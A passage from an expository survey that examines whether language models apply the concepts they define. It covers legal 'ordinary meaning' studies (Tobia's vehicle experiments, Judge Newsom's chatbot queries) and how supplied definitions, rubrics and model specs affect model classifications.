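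Beger and colleagues also emphasize that when a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But the figure is almost guaranteed to be low, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The rate at which models with correct programs give wrong answers is more informative.

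They also ran a control that the original study lacked, retesting GPT-5.4 in two ways on twenty puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without the task of producing new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of the apparent conflict between tasks on these puzzles could be ordinary unreliability within each task.

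### Three explanations of a gap

A model that defines haikus correctly but sometimes writes 5-8-5 poems might have any of three problems. It might have a different concept that it applies coherently, so that its definition is only a recitation. Its concept might be incoherent, with one task drawing on one idea of a haiku and another task on a different one. Or it might have the right concept and fail to carry it out, for example by miscounting syllables. Each explanation predicts something different:

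| | Different but coherent | Incoherent | Failure of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poems it writes** | Follow one wrong rule | Follow no single rule | Usually right, but worse as the prompt gets harder |
| **Verdict on a 5-8-5 poem** | Always a haiku | Depends on the task | Depends on whether it counts correctly |
| **Verdict when told that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables** | Still a haiku | Still depends on the task | Not a haiku |

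A low rate of self-contradiction, such as DeepSeek-R1's 2%, is consistent with the model having a coherent but different concept. Confirming this would require finding a rule that predicts R1's errors, and the published error rates don't show whether one exists. A model that miscounts a poem's syllables the same way when writing and when judging would also seem coherent, so it helps to give the model the syllable counts.

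GPT-5.2's judgments about software terms may be a better example of a coherent difference. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of its explanations for rejecting correct definitions. In 62% of them, the version with reasoning made accurate criticisms but demanded more than the standard does. It seems to apply a stricter threshold for correct definitions, much as Tom applies a stricter threshold for vehicles than Ruth does.

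Mancoridis and colleagues favor incoherence as the explanation, and their best evidence is the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they asked for each verdict only once. If GPT-4o would have changed many of its verdicts when asked again, its 32% score would partly reflect inconsistent answers rather than a conflict between two ideas. More contradictions between tasks than within one task would be evidence of incoherence, but on the grid puzzles the difference was small.

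The ABAB poem looks more like a failure of execution. GPT-4o stated the rule correctly and correctly judged that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, which was enough to identify the error in its line. The high error rate for generating game theory examples, where models had to satisfy several numerical constraints at once, also suggests a failure of execution.

If execution is the problem, help with the intermediate steps should close the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studied a similar gap in reasoning about what other people believe and want. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognized mental states in 99.4% of cases but answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge correctly. Interventions such as step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the gap, so at least some of it was probably a failure to use knowledge the model had.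 The gap was small on other benchmarks, and in one case reversed.

Extended reasoning also helped with the grid puzzles. When Beger and colleagues switched it off, the share of puzzles on which Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. This is weaker evidence about execution, because Claude also wrote fewer correct programs without extended reasoning and may have failed to work out the rule.

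Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by rerunning the original benchmark and asking each question several times, with and without supplying the intermediate steps. Giving the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly would show how much of the remaining gap is specific to models.

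## Dictionaries, surveys and language models on the ordinary meaning of words

Courts often use a definition to decide how to classify something, and someone can lose money or spend years in prison as a result. The standard example is a rule banning vehicles from a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1958. The rule clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans skateboards. Real courts have disagreed about aircraft. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a "vehicle" under a criminal statute, because the word doesn't cover airplanes in everyday speech. In 1973 Iowa's highest court held that an aircraft was a vehicle.

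Many American judges try to settle such disputes by finding the "ordinary meaning" of a text, which is roughly what its words would communicate to ordinary people. According to *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, a 2021 search found the phrase in about 223,000 US cases. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during oral argument that polling a hundred ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful approach. Judges rarely do this. They usually look in a dictionary or rely on their own sense of the word, which is risky because people overestimate how many others share their verdicts. Some have also begun to search large collections of text, called corpora, to see how writers use a word.

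### Judging an "ailac"

In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) tested whether dictionaries and corpora lead to the same verdicts that people give when asked directly. He recruited 206 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group said whether each of ten items, such as a bicycle or an airplane, was a vehicle.

The second group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle": "a means of carrying or transporting something", or "an agent of transmission". But Tobia told them it defined a made-up word, "ailac", and asked whether each item was an ailac. This stopped them from using their own concept of a vehicle instead of the definition. The third group saw the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news articles, such as "electric" and "motor", and nine extracts with "ailac" in place of "vehicle".

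Tobia then repeated the experiment with 96 US judges, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 201 members of the public. He extended the list to 25 items, including some that he expected people to reject even though they fit the definition, such as crutches, a zip line and a baby carrier worn on the shoulder.

Among those who judged the items directly, all three populations split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, and they also disagreed about skateboards. Legal training made little difference to these judgments or to how people applied the definition.

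The definition made judges include more, while the examples of usage made them include less. Most judges who worked from the definition accepted the baby carrier, and 32% accepted crutches, compared with 8% of judges who used their own concept. Only 25% of judges who worked from usage accepted a horse-drawn carriage, compared with about 83% of those who used their own concept. About a third of the usage group also rejected buses, which every judge who used their own concept had accepted.

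A separate experiment helps to explain the pattern. Eighty-two people rated how far they agreed that each of the original ten items was "a prototypical vehicle" and that it was "technically a vehicle". Tobia correlated these ratings with the share of people in each of the original groups who had said yes:

| Basis for the yes-or-no verdicts | Correlation with "prototypical" | Correlation with "technically" |
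|---|---|---|
| Own concept | .72 | .99 |
| Dictionary definition | .58 | .95 |
| Examples of usage | .93 | .72 |

Writers mostly use "vehicle" for cars, so people who see only examples of usage learn what a typical vehicle is like but not that an airplane also counts. In some corpora, no writer calls an airplane a vehicle, yet most people say it is one when asked. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for inferring from such an absence that the word doesn't apply.

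The table also suggests that direct verdicts aren't a neutral reference. People asked "Is an airplane a vehicle?" seem to have answered in the technical sense, whereas someone reading a sign at a park gate might think only of typical vehicles.

### How far a definition can replace people's verdicts

On the first ten items, verdicts based on the definition correlated at .93 with direct verdicts. But most of those items were vehicles on any reasonable view, so even a definition that was too broad could do well. The definition's main fault appeared only when Tobia added items like the zip line. A tester who had stopped at the first ten might have concluded that the dictionary was a good substitute for asking people.

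Judges, students and members of the public also disagreed among themselves about whether the definition covered a drone, a pogo stick or a zip line. It is debatable, for example, whether a pogo stick is a means of carrying someone. A judge who cites a dictionary may therefore still be relying on personal judgment about what the definition covers.

In a final experiment, 2,835 people judged items for ten words, including *weapon*, *labor*, *furniture* and *food*. Tobia then calculated error rates for this experiment and the previous one. He counted an item as part of the category if more than a certain share of the direct group accepted it, and counted anyone in the other groups who disagreed as wrong. Because it is unclear how many people must agree before something is part of a word's ordinary meaning, he tried three cutoffs. He also calculated the average difference between the percentage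 of people who said yes in the direct group and the percentage in each other group.

| | Judges, *vehicle*: definition | Judges, *vehicle*: usage | Public, ten words: definition | Public, ten words: usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a 50% cutoff | 29.9% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 41.9% |
| Error with a 75% cutoff | 43.3% | 22.8% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| Error with a 90% cutoff | 50.8% | 20.5% | 41.3% | 39.5% |
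| Average difference in percentages | 22.4 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 25.1 |

A stricter cutoff leaves fewer things in the category, so a broad definition looks worse and, for *vehicle*, the narrow examples of usage look better. A court that chooses between a dictionary and a corpus is therefore partly choosing how broadly to read the word.

The first three rows exaggerate the harm done by relying on a definition, because they count ordinary disagreement as error. If people split evenly over canoes, half of them count as wrong whatever they base their answers on. The direct group would also have an error rate if Tobia scored it this way. The last row avoids this problem. Some of the 22-point difference among judges could be chance, since each group had only about thirty judges, but the larger groups of law students still differed by 17 points with the definition and 25 with usage.

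For the ten words, the dictionary figures in the table come from people who saw the full entry, which sometimes included examples. The entry for *vehicle*, for instance, mentions planes and trains. Other people saw the definition without examples, and their error rate with the 75% cutoff was 46.9%, compared with 36.4% for those who saw the full entry. So a definition may be a better guide when it comes with a few examples, at least by that cutoff.

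Tobia took the *vehicle* example, its definition and the method of searching a corpus from a 2018 article by Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, who favor using corpora in court. In their reply, *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), Lee and Mouritsen object to the design of the study, including the corpus condition and the missing context. The objection about context is a good one, because a real judge already knows English, has read the rest of the statute and can run further searches. Tobia's figures estimate how often someone would go wrong with only the definition or only the examples of usage, and he accepts that they don't estimate how often courts go wrong.

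### Why the law may not follow the majority

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle every case. All the judges in Tobia's direct group agreed that an ambulance is a vehicle, but many of them would presumably rely on the rule's purpose, rather than the meaning of "vehicle", and let one into the park to collect an injured jogger.

What a word covers also depends on the rest of the sentence. Tobia suggests that "any and all vehicles" could reasonably cover bicycles, while "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" points toward things that resemble cars and trucks. People might judge a bicycle differently under these two rules without changing their concept of a vehicle. Tobia takes no position on whether ordinary meaning should decide cases, and concludes that judges will probably have to consider context, history and purpose in hard ones.

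Ordinary people may not expect the law to follow everyday usage. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* describes experiments in which people deferred to legal experts about what the words in a law mean. It argues that courts should presume a legal meaning instead of an everyday one. If that is right, asking people whether a canoe is a vehicle is the wrong way to find out what "vehicle" means in a statute, because people reading the statute would leave that question to lawyers.

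On the other hand, people can plan their lives around a law only if they can tell what it forbids. Someone who rides a bicycle through the park after reading the sign has a reasonable complaint if a court applies a meaning that few people would have guessed. That argument is strongest when nearly everyone agrees about an item, and it doesn't help a court with items people disagree about, such as canoes.

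### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim by James Snell, who had installed a trampoline in the ground in a customer's yard. A child was later injured on it. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", so the parties argued over whether installing the trampoline was landscaping.

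Judge Kevin Newsom started with dictionary definitions of "landscaping" and tested them against counterexamples. Requiring natural materials would exclude walkways and accent lights, which he thought should count. Requiring that the work be done for the sake of appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which he had done himself and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, just as many people can classify something without being able to state a rule.

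Newsom then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It defined the word as changing the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical reasons, and its examples included paths, fences and water features. Newsom thought this answer sensible. He also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, and Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer.

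The court decided the case without these answers. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. But Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges consider using language models as one tool among several.

His first question was a definition test, and ChatGPT's definition had the same weakness as the one Tobia used. Building a garage alters the visible features of a yard for practical purposes, but few people would call it landscaping. The second question was a classification test. ChatGPT supported its verdict by repeating the definition almost word for word, so the second answer adds little to the first and may be wrong if the definition was too broad.

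Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" someone, and Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier. Rosenbaum (2024), another judge on the court, used the traditional method of looking up the two words separately and combining their definitions. She concluded that pointing a gun is not physical restraint, although the court's earlier decisions required the judges to treat it as restraint.

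Newsom agreed with her. Because dictionaries don't define the whole phrase, he also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The wording varied, which worried him at first, but every answer involved bodily contact or some physical object. He decided that the variation was a good sign, reasoning that people on the street would also phrase their answers differently around a common core.

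That comparison confuses consistency with consensus, because ten answers from one model show how stable that model is, not how far ten people would agree. Agreement between the three models is not much better evidence, since models agree with one another more than people do on other questions about words. The thirty definitions contained no sign that courts disagree, though by Rosenbaum's count at least five other federal appeals courts require more than a pointed gun and four others do not.

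The details that varied between answers could also matter. One of Claude's ten answers mentioned blocking someone's path, and two of the courts that took the broader view had cases in which robbers blocked someone's path or the doors of a bank. Newsom asked the models for a meaning, because that is what he looks for in a dictionary, and deliberately did not ask whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier. He did that classification himself, so nobody learned whether the models would have applied their own definitions as he did.

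### What happens when the question changes

*Prompting from the bench*, by Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min, Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider (FAccT conference, June 2026), tests language models on their verdicts about cases instead of their definitions of words. It uses 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. More than 1,300 American native speakers of English had already judged whether the policies covered the losses.

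The fifteen models were GPT-4, GPT-2 and versions of Llama, OLMo, Ministral and Gemma with up to 70 billion parameters. Most had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. This was deliberate, because Newsom mainly argues that models learn ordinary usage from the enormous amount of text they train on. GPT-4 was the most capable of the fifteen, and far stronger models have since replaced it.

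The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. In the simplest version, they asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no". In others, they reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options in either order.

With the plainest wording, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes. Across all fifteen models, only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. When the researchers changed the statement Llama-70B had to agree with from "John is covered by the insurance" to "John is not covered by the insurance", the share of disputes in which it found coverage shifted by 44 percentage points, and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

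One odd answer in nine is enough to break unanimity, but most of the models also did badly on a less strict measure. Overall, 32% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on the same dispute, compared with an average of 36% for coin flips. GPT-4 did better, at about 18%, and gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

Some of the inconsistency probably has nothing to do with the meaning of words. A model that always answered "yes", or always chose the first option, would find coverage under five of the wordings and no coverage under the other four. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as we would expect if it were doing something like this.

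Some of the nine wordings were also less fair than others. One asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, a question the researchers acknowledge is hard for people too. Four of the wordings accounted for two-thirds of the dissenting verdicts. Even without those four, models were unanimous in only a third of cases. Nobody gave people the nine wordings, so we don't know how often people would have changed their verdicts. They would surely have changed some, as people did when Hampton reworded the question about elevators.

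The researchers then compared each model's leaning toward coverage with the share of people who found coverage. They report $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in people's verdicts that a straight-line prediction from the model accounts for:

| Model, with its best wording | $R^2$ | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .60 | 83% |
| Llama-70B, trained to follow instructions | .52 | 79% |
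| Ministral-8B | .27 | 69% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | 61% |

No other model exceeded .25. The percentages in the last column are biased upward because the researchers used the human answers to choose both the wording and the cutoff for counting a model's leaning as a yes.

They argue that being wrong about one case in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. They don't report how often a single person would match the majority on these disputes, so we can't tell whether the alternative is any better. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students matched the majority 83% of the time, the same as GPT-4 here. The items were too different for a real comparison, but 83% could be about what one ordinary speaker would achieve. A judge looking for ordinary meaning wants to know what most speakers think, so a tool that is only as accurate as one speaker would not help much.

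At least one of GPT-4's errors may be due to the question. In it, Belinda's insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and she floods her floor with paint from a cracked bathtub. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, while only 17% of people did. The researchers had added an instruction to the original dispute, telling GPT-4 to consider only how speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is an internal source, and people may have said no because paint isn't water.

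Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave fairly stable answers when they reworded the question, but its answers still did not match people's verdicts well. A judge who gets the same answer several times has therefore learned little about what people would say.

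### What the answers are evidence of

In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Waldon and colleagues examined Newsom's own questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" and found that small changes to the prompts could reverse the models' conclusions. A lawyer could therefore keep rewording a question until a model gave the desired answer. Waldon and colleagues chose their changes to reverse the conclusions and studied only two examples, so their results don't show how often wording changes made without that aim would alter a model's answer.

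They also argue that a plausible answer may not come from the source Newsom has in mind. He expects a model to draw on the many ways people use "landscaping" in advertisements, blog posts and news stories, but its training text also includes dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions of what words mean. A model asked for a definition may be summarizing what people say about the word instead of working out how they use it. Asking a chatbot would then be more like consulting several dictionaries at once than conducting a survey, and the answer may be too broad in the same way as a dictionary definition.

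Tobia's results suggest that a model's definition of "vehicle" might be too narrow if it were based purely on usage, because writers seldom mention that an airplane is a vehicle. This is less of a worry for a model than for his usage group, whose verdicts were too narrow but who saw only 47 common words and nine extracts. Newsom cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on at least 400 billion words, and a model could pick up indirect evidence about airplanes from that much text that no person could get from nine extracts.

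### The case for using models anyway

David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue that models need only be harder to misuse than the methods courts already have, so those who favor using models don't have to show that models are as good as a survey. Judges can also pick the dictionary that suits them, and they rarely explain why they chose one definition over another. Newsom published his questions and, in *Deleon*, all thirty answers to his repeated query. Anyone can try the same questions for little or no money, and models can define phrases that dictionaries leave out.

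The best evidence on this side comes from comparing models with courts. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez asked judges, lawyers, members of the public and language models questions about ordinary meaning from past US cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the public on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where the public had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public consensus at least as well as the courts did. Courts are the right comparison because a judge who doesn't ask a model will usually rely on personal intuition and a dictionary, not on a poll.

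However, Martínez used yes-or-no questions, the format that *Prompting from the bench* found least likely to produce an unusual verdict. In a real dispute, each side would propose the wording that suited it. A court could reduce this problem by fixing several wordings before anyone saw the answers and discounting the result if the verdicts differed. It would also do better to ask for verdicts on the disputed item and similar ones, as well as a definition.

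A small survey may still be the better choice when a lot is at stake. A random sample of a hundred speakers of American English would usually come within about ten percentage points of the result from questioning every living speaker, which Newsom imagines and calls totally unrealistic. That is precise enough to tell a word that nearly everyone would apply from one that people disagree about applying. The survey would also show the disagreement, which none of Newsom's thirty definitions did.

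Models could help with interpretation without knowing what most people think. Waldon and colleagues propose a "dialectical" use of AI that does not assume the model has good judgment. For example, a judge might ask a model for cases that a dictionary definition gets wrong. Some suggestions would be bad, as many of Opus's counterexamples were, but the judge could reject those. A good one would show a flaw in the definition, as Newsom's regraded yard did.

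## Whether a supplied definition controls a model's classifications

Someone who has a language model sort text usually wants it to use a word as they have defined it, unlike a judge looking for the word's ordinary meaning. A researcher might give a model a definition of "hateful" and have it label ten thousand posts. A developer might give it a rubric, or list of criteria, for grading another model's answers. A social media company might give it a moderation policy. Meta's runs to about 26,000 words, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

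A model has usually already learned a meaning for the word being defined. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez give the example of the message "you are awful at this". It may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it would not count as hate speech under a definition that covers only attacks on protected groups. A model that flags the message under both definitions is probably following its own idea of toxicity.

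If a supplied definition controls a model's classifications, they should change when a change in the definition's meaning affects the cases being classified, but not when only its wording changes. People don't fully meet this standard either. For example, Tobia's participants disagreed about whether a dictionary definition of "vehicle" covered a pogo stick.

### The concept a model starts with

That example comes from *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), in which Casanova and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. They used five collections of messages that people had already labeled, two from social media and one each from game chat, news comments and a forum. Each collection had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. Every model labeled 1,000 messages from each collection, first with only the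 category's name and then with various definitions and examples.

To find out what a model already took a word to mean, the researchers asked it to describe the concept in its own words. Six embedding models then scored how similar the description was to the collection's official definition. Models whose descriptions were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately. The correlation was .41 after allowing for differences between collections, so this similarity accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. When the prompt included the official definition, the correlation fell to .25 and was no longer statistically significant, as we would expect if the definition partly replaced the model's own concept.

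A model's description of a concept therefore predicts its classifications to some extent, as people's own lists of properties did in Djalal and colleagues' regression. General ability could also explain the link, because a more capable model may both describe concepts and label messages better.

### How many errors a matching definition corrects

With only the name of the category, the models agreed with the human labels 80.3% of the time. With the matching definition, they agreed 82.0% of the time. That small gain conceals more movement, because the definition changed 11.3% of the labels. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one. If $c$ is the percentage of labels corrected and $b$ the percentage spoiled, then

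$$c+b=11.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c-b=82.0-80.3=1.7$$

The models started with 19.7 errors per hundred labels. The definition corrected 6.5 of these, about a third, and introduced 4.8 new ones.

Casanova and colleagues report a similar overall figure of 34.8%, but it pools every kind of prompt they tried, including definitions written for other collections, so it doesn't measure what a correct definition achieves.

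The models also gave each label a confidence score from 0 to 100. With all the prompts pooled again, a new prompt corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. The least confident errors were also hard to correct, and many of them were on one-word game messages such as "noob", where no definition could supply the missing context.

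In a separate test on six of the models, the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. Together, these steps corrected only 18.7% of errors overall and 8.5% of the most confident ones. The models could see their previous answers, which may have made them more likely to repeat those answers.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that a model's existing concept limits what a prompt can do. However, some of the confident errors may reflect mistakes in the labels. If the people who labeled the messages departed from the official definition, a model that followed it would be marked wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis on a collection designed to reduce bias in the labels, and prompts still corrected fewer than half of each model's errors, but those labels could contain mistakes too. Having people relabel a sample of the uncorrected errors, with the definition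 in front of them, would show how many the models actually got wrong.

### What a wrong definition does

The researchers also gave the models definitions written for other collections, and the models did respond to them. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's group identity, made the models flag too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points.

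It is harder to tell how closely the models followed the supplied definitions, because the researchers scored every verdict against the original labels. A model that applied a wrong definition perfectly would lose points wherever the definition conflicted with the labels. High accuracy under a wrong definition could therefore mean that the model ignored it.

One wrong definition, written for comments on Fox News, had a higher average accuracy than the matching definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), but the two averages are not comparable. The first leaves out the Fox News comments, because the definition is the right one for them, and those comments are among the hardest to label. For the six models with a published breakdown, leaving them out raises accuracy without any definition from 79.6% to 81.5%, which is more than enough to explain the 0.6-point difference.

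In Casanova and colleagues' results, the choice of definition and the choice of model seem to matter about equally. Averaged across collections, accuracy differs by about 6 points between the best and worst definitions, and the average difference between models is 5 points. They say the definition matters more, but they compare that 5-point average with a 17-point difference between definitions on the Fox News comments alone, where definitions made the most difference.

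The models were about as confident with a wrong definition as with the matching one. Their average confidence was between 85% and 91% with wrong definitions, and 88% with matching ones. This needn't be a fault, because a model can be sure that a case fits a definition even if the definition is wrong. But users can't tell from a model's confidence that they have supplied the wrong definition.

### The same accuracy with different verdicts

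Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a definition. The table below shows an invented example of a model applying two definitions of "toxic" to the same four messages.

| Message | Human label | "Any insult" | "An attack on a group" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are awful at this | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| People from that town are all thieves | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| I played like an idiot today | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
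| Good game, everyone | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| **Accuracy** | | 75% | 75% |

The model classifies three out of four messages correctly under each definition, but its verdicts differ on half of the messages because it flags a harmless message under the first definition and misses an insult under the second. In general, two sets of yes-or-no verdicts with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ can differ on up to a fraction $e_1+e_2$ of the items. If each set is 84% accurate, they could differ on anywhere from none to 32% of the items.

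In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, found this pattern in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model classified 2,563 hateful and 1,165 non-hateful test sentences under seven definitions of hate speech. Four of the definitions give an idea of the range:

| Definition | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrongly flagged | Llama: missed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: wrongly flagged | Qwen: missed |
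|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 501 | 84 | 87% | 361 | 133 |
| Restrictive | 84% | 424 | 179 | 88% | 264 | 183 |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 86% | 368 | 143 | 89% | 330 | 89 |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 84% | 544 | 53 | 81% | 249 | 469 |

Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% for all seven definitions, but it missed more than three times as many hateful sentences with the restrictive definition as with the Croatian one. Qwen's accuracy varied more, mainly because of the Croatian definition. Qwen classified 20% of the sentences differently depending on which definition it was given.

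The Croatian definition, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred, made Qwen flag less and Llama flag more. Some of Qwen's extra misses may be correct under that definition. One test sentence compares women unfavorably with dirt, which is contemptuous but arguably doesn't incite violence or hatred. Dragomir used the same labels for all seven definitions, so leaving that sentence unflagged would count as an error even if the definition excludes it. Llama's change is harder to defend, because it flagged 85% of the insults aimed at individuals, up from 55% with the basic definition, although neither definition covers them.

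The clearest evidence comes from sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful". The restrictive definition explicitly excludes statements that criticize hateful content, so it agrees with the label. Adding this exclusion raised Llama's accuracy on these sentences from 3% with the basic definition to 22%. But Llama still flagged most of them as hate speech, and Qwen flagged just over half. Both models are small and old, so current ones may well do better.

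### Reversing a criterion and rewording it

A researcher can edit one criterion in a rubric and keep everything else the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B grade answers to medical questions, then reversed the meaning of the criteria. If Qwen was following the criteria, its verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another.

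A strong prior concept is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. It often missed changes in the answer as well as changes in the criterion. Reversing a criterion may also not always have required a new verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose".

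Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, ran the opposite test, changing the wording but not the meaning. They took twelve criteria for emotional support conversations, such as asking about someone's situation before giving advice. Each criterion appeared as a plain requirement and as an equivalent negative one, and also in two equivalent versions with a condition or an exception. Six inexpensive current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave different verdicts to equivalent versions in 11% to 15% of cases. At least one verdict in each such pair must be wrong, so at least 5.5% to 7.5% of all verdicts were wrong. This assumes the versions were equivalent, but Claude wrote them and nobody reviewed them before the experiment.

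In one case, the rubric said that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then ruled that this violated the requirement. Haiku evidently knew what a summary was but misread the double negative, so it made an error in applying the rubric rather than using a different concept. More capable models seem to have less trouble. On a set of short test conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 never changed its verdict between the plain and negative English versions, although it could reason at greater length than the other models.

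### Principles that developers write

Developers also train models to follow written principles, such as those OpenAI publishes in its Model Spec. Words in it such as "objective" are as open to interpretation as "toxic". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to search for cases where such principles are unclear.

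The researchers began with 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, along with versions that leaned toward one or the other, which produced more than 410,000 requests in total. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

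Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it. For a request $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\big)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two values, $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$'s answer on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. If half the models score 5 on one value and the other half score 1, the standard deviation for that value is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement and found over 70,000 requests on which the models diverged substantially.

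They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five answers failed for 0.7% of low-disagreement requests and 9.7% of high-disagreement requests. The researchers reason that a wide range of answers should include an acceptable one, so if all fail, the principles may conflict. For example, refusing a risky request that might be legitimate research can violate the principle "assume best intentions", while helping can violate a safety restriction.

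Disagreement therefore helps find such conflicts but is far from proof of one, since at least one answer passed for about nine in ten of the high-disagreement requests.

The three judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. They would have agreed on 51% to 54% if they had flagged answers at random at the same rates. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science violated the principle of factual accuracy.

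Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as signs that the text is unclear. The text may not say whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. But o3 and Claude could also have different concepts of accuracy, just as Ruth and Tom have different concepts of a vehicle. The remedy depends on the cause. If a park's by-laws ban vehicles without saying whether the ban applies at night, adding a sentence will settle the question. If the by-laws don't mention skateboards, a ruling will settle that case, but Ruth and Tom may disagree again when someone arrives on a scooter.

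Giving the same cases to people would help separate the two explanations. If people who read the principle mostly agree, the models probably have unusual concepts, but if they also disagree, the text probably doesn't settle the question. A tester could also ask the judges, without showing them the Model Spec, whether a curriculum that omits evolution is accurate. If o3 and Claude still disagreed, the difference would not come from the document. Asking each judge twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from judges giving inconsistent answers to the same question.

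Another approach is to tell the judges how to interpret the rules, for instance by following their literal text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such instructions should reduce disagreement on average without changing the rules, but in its experiments some instructions did not do so consistently.

### Adding examples and past rulings

Users can add worked examples, such as a ruling on skateboards, to a definition. The benefit of examples varies a lot between tasks. For toxic messages, Casanova and colleagues found that models were 81.5% accurate with four labeled examples, 82.0% with the matching definition, and 81.6% with both. For irony and subjective statements, accuracy was 65.1% with only the name of the category, 68.5% with a definition, and 78.8% with four examples. The examples may have contained information about how people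 had labeled these texts that the definitions left out.

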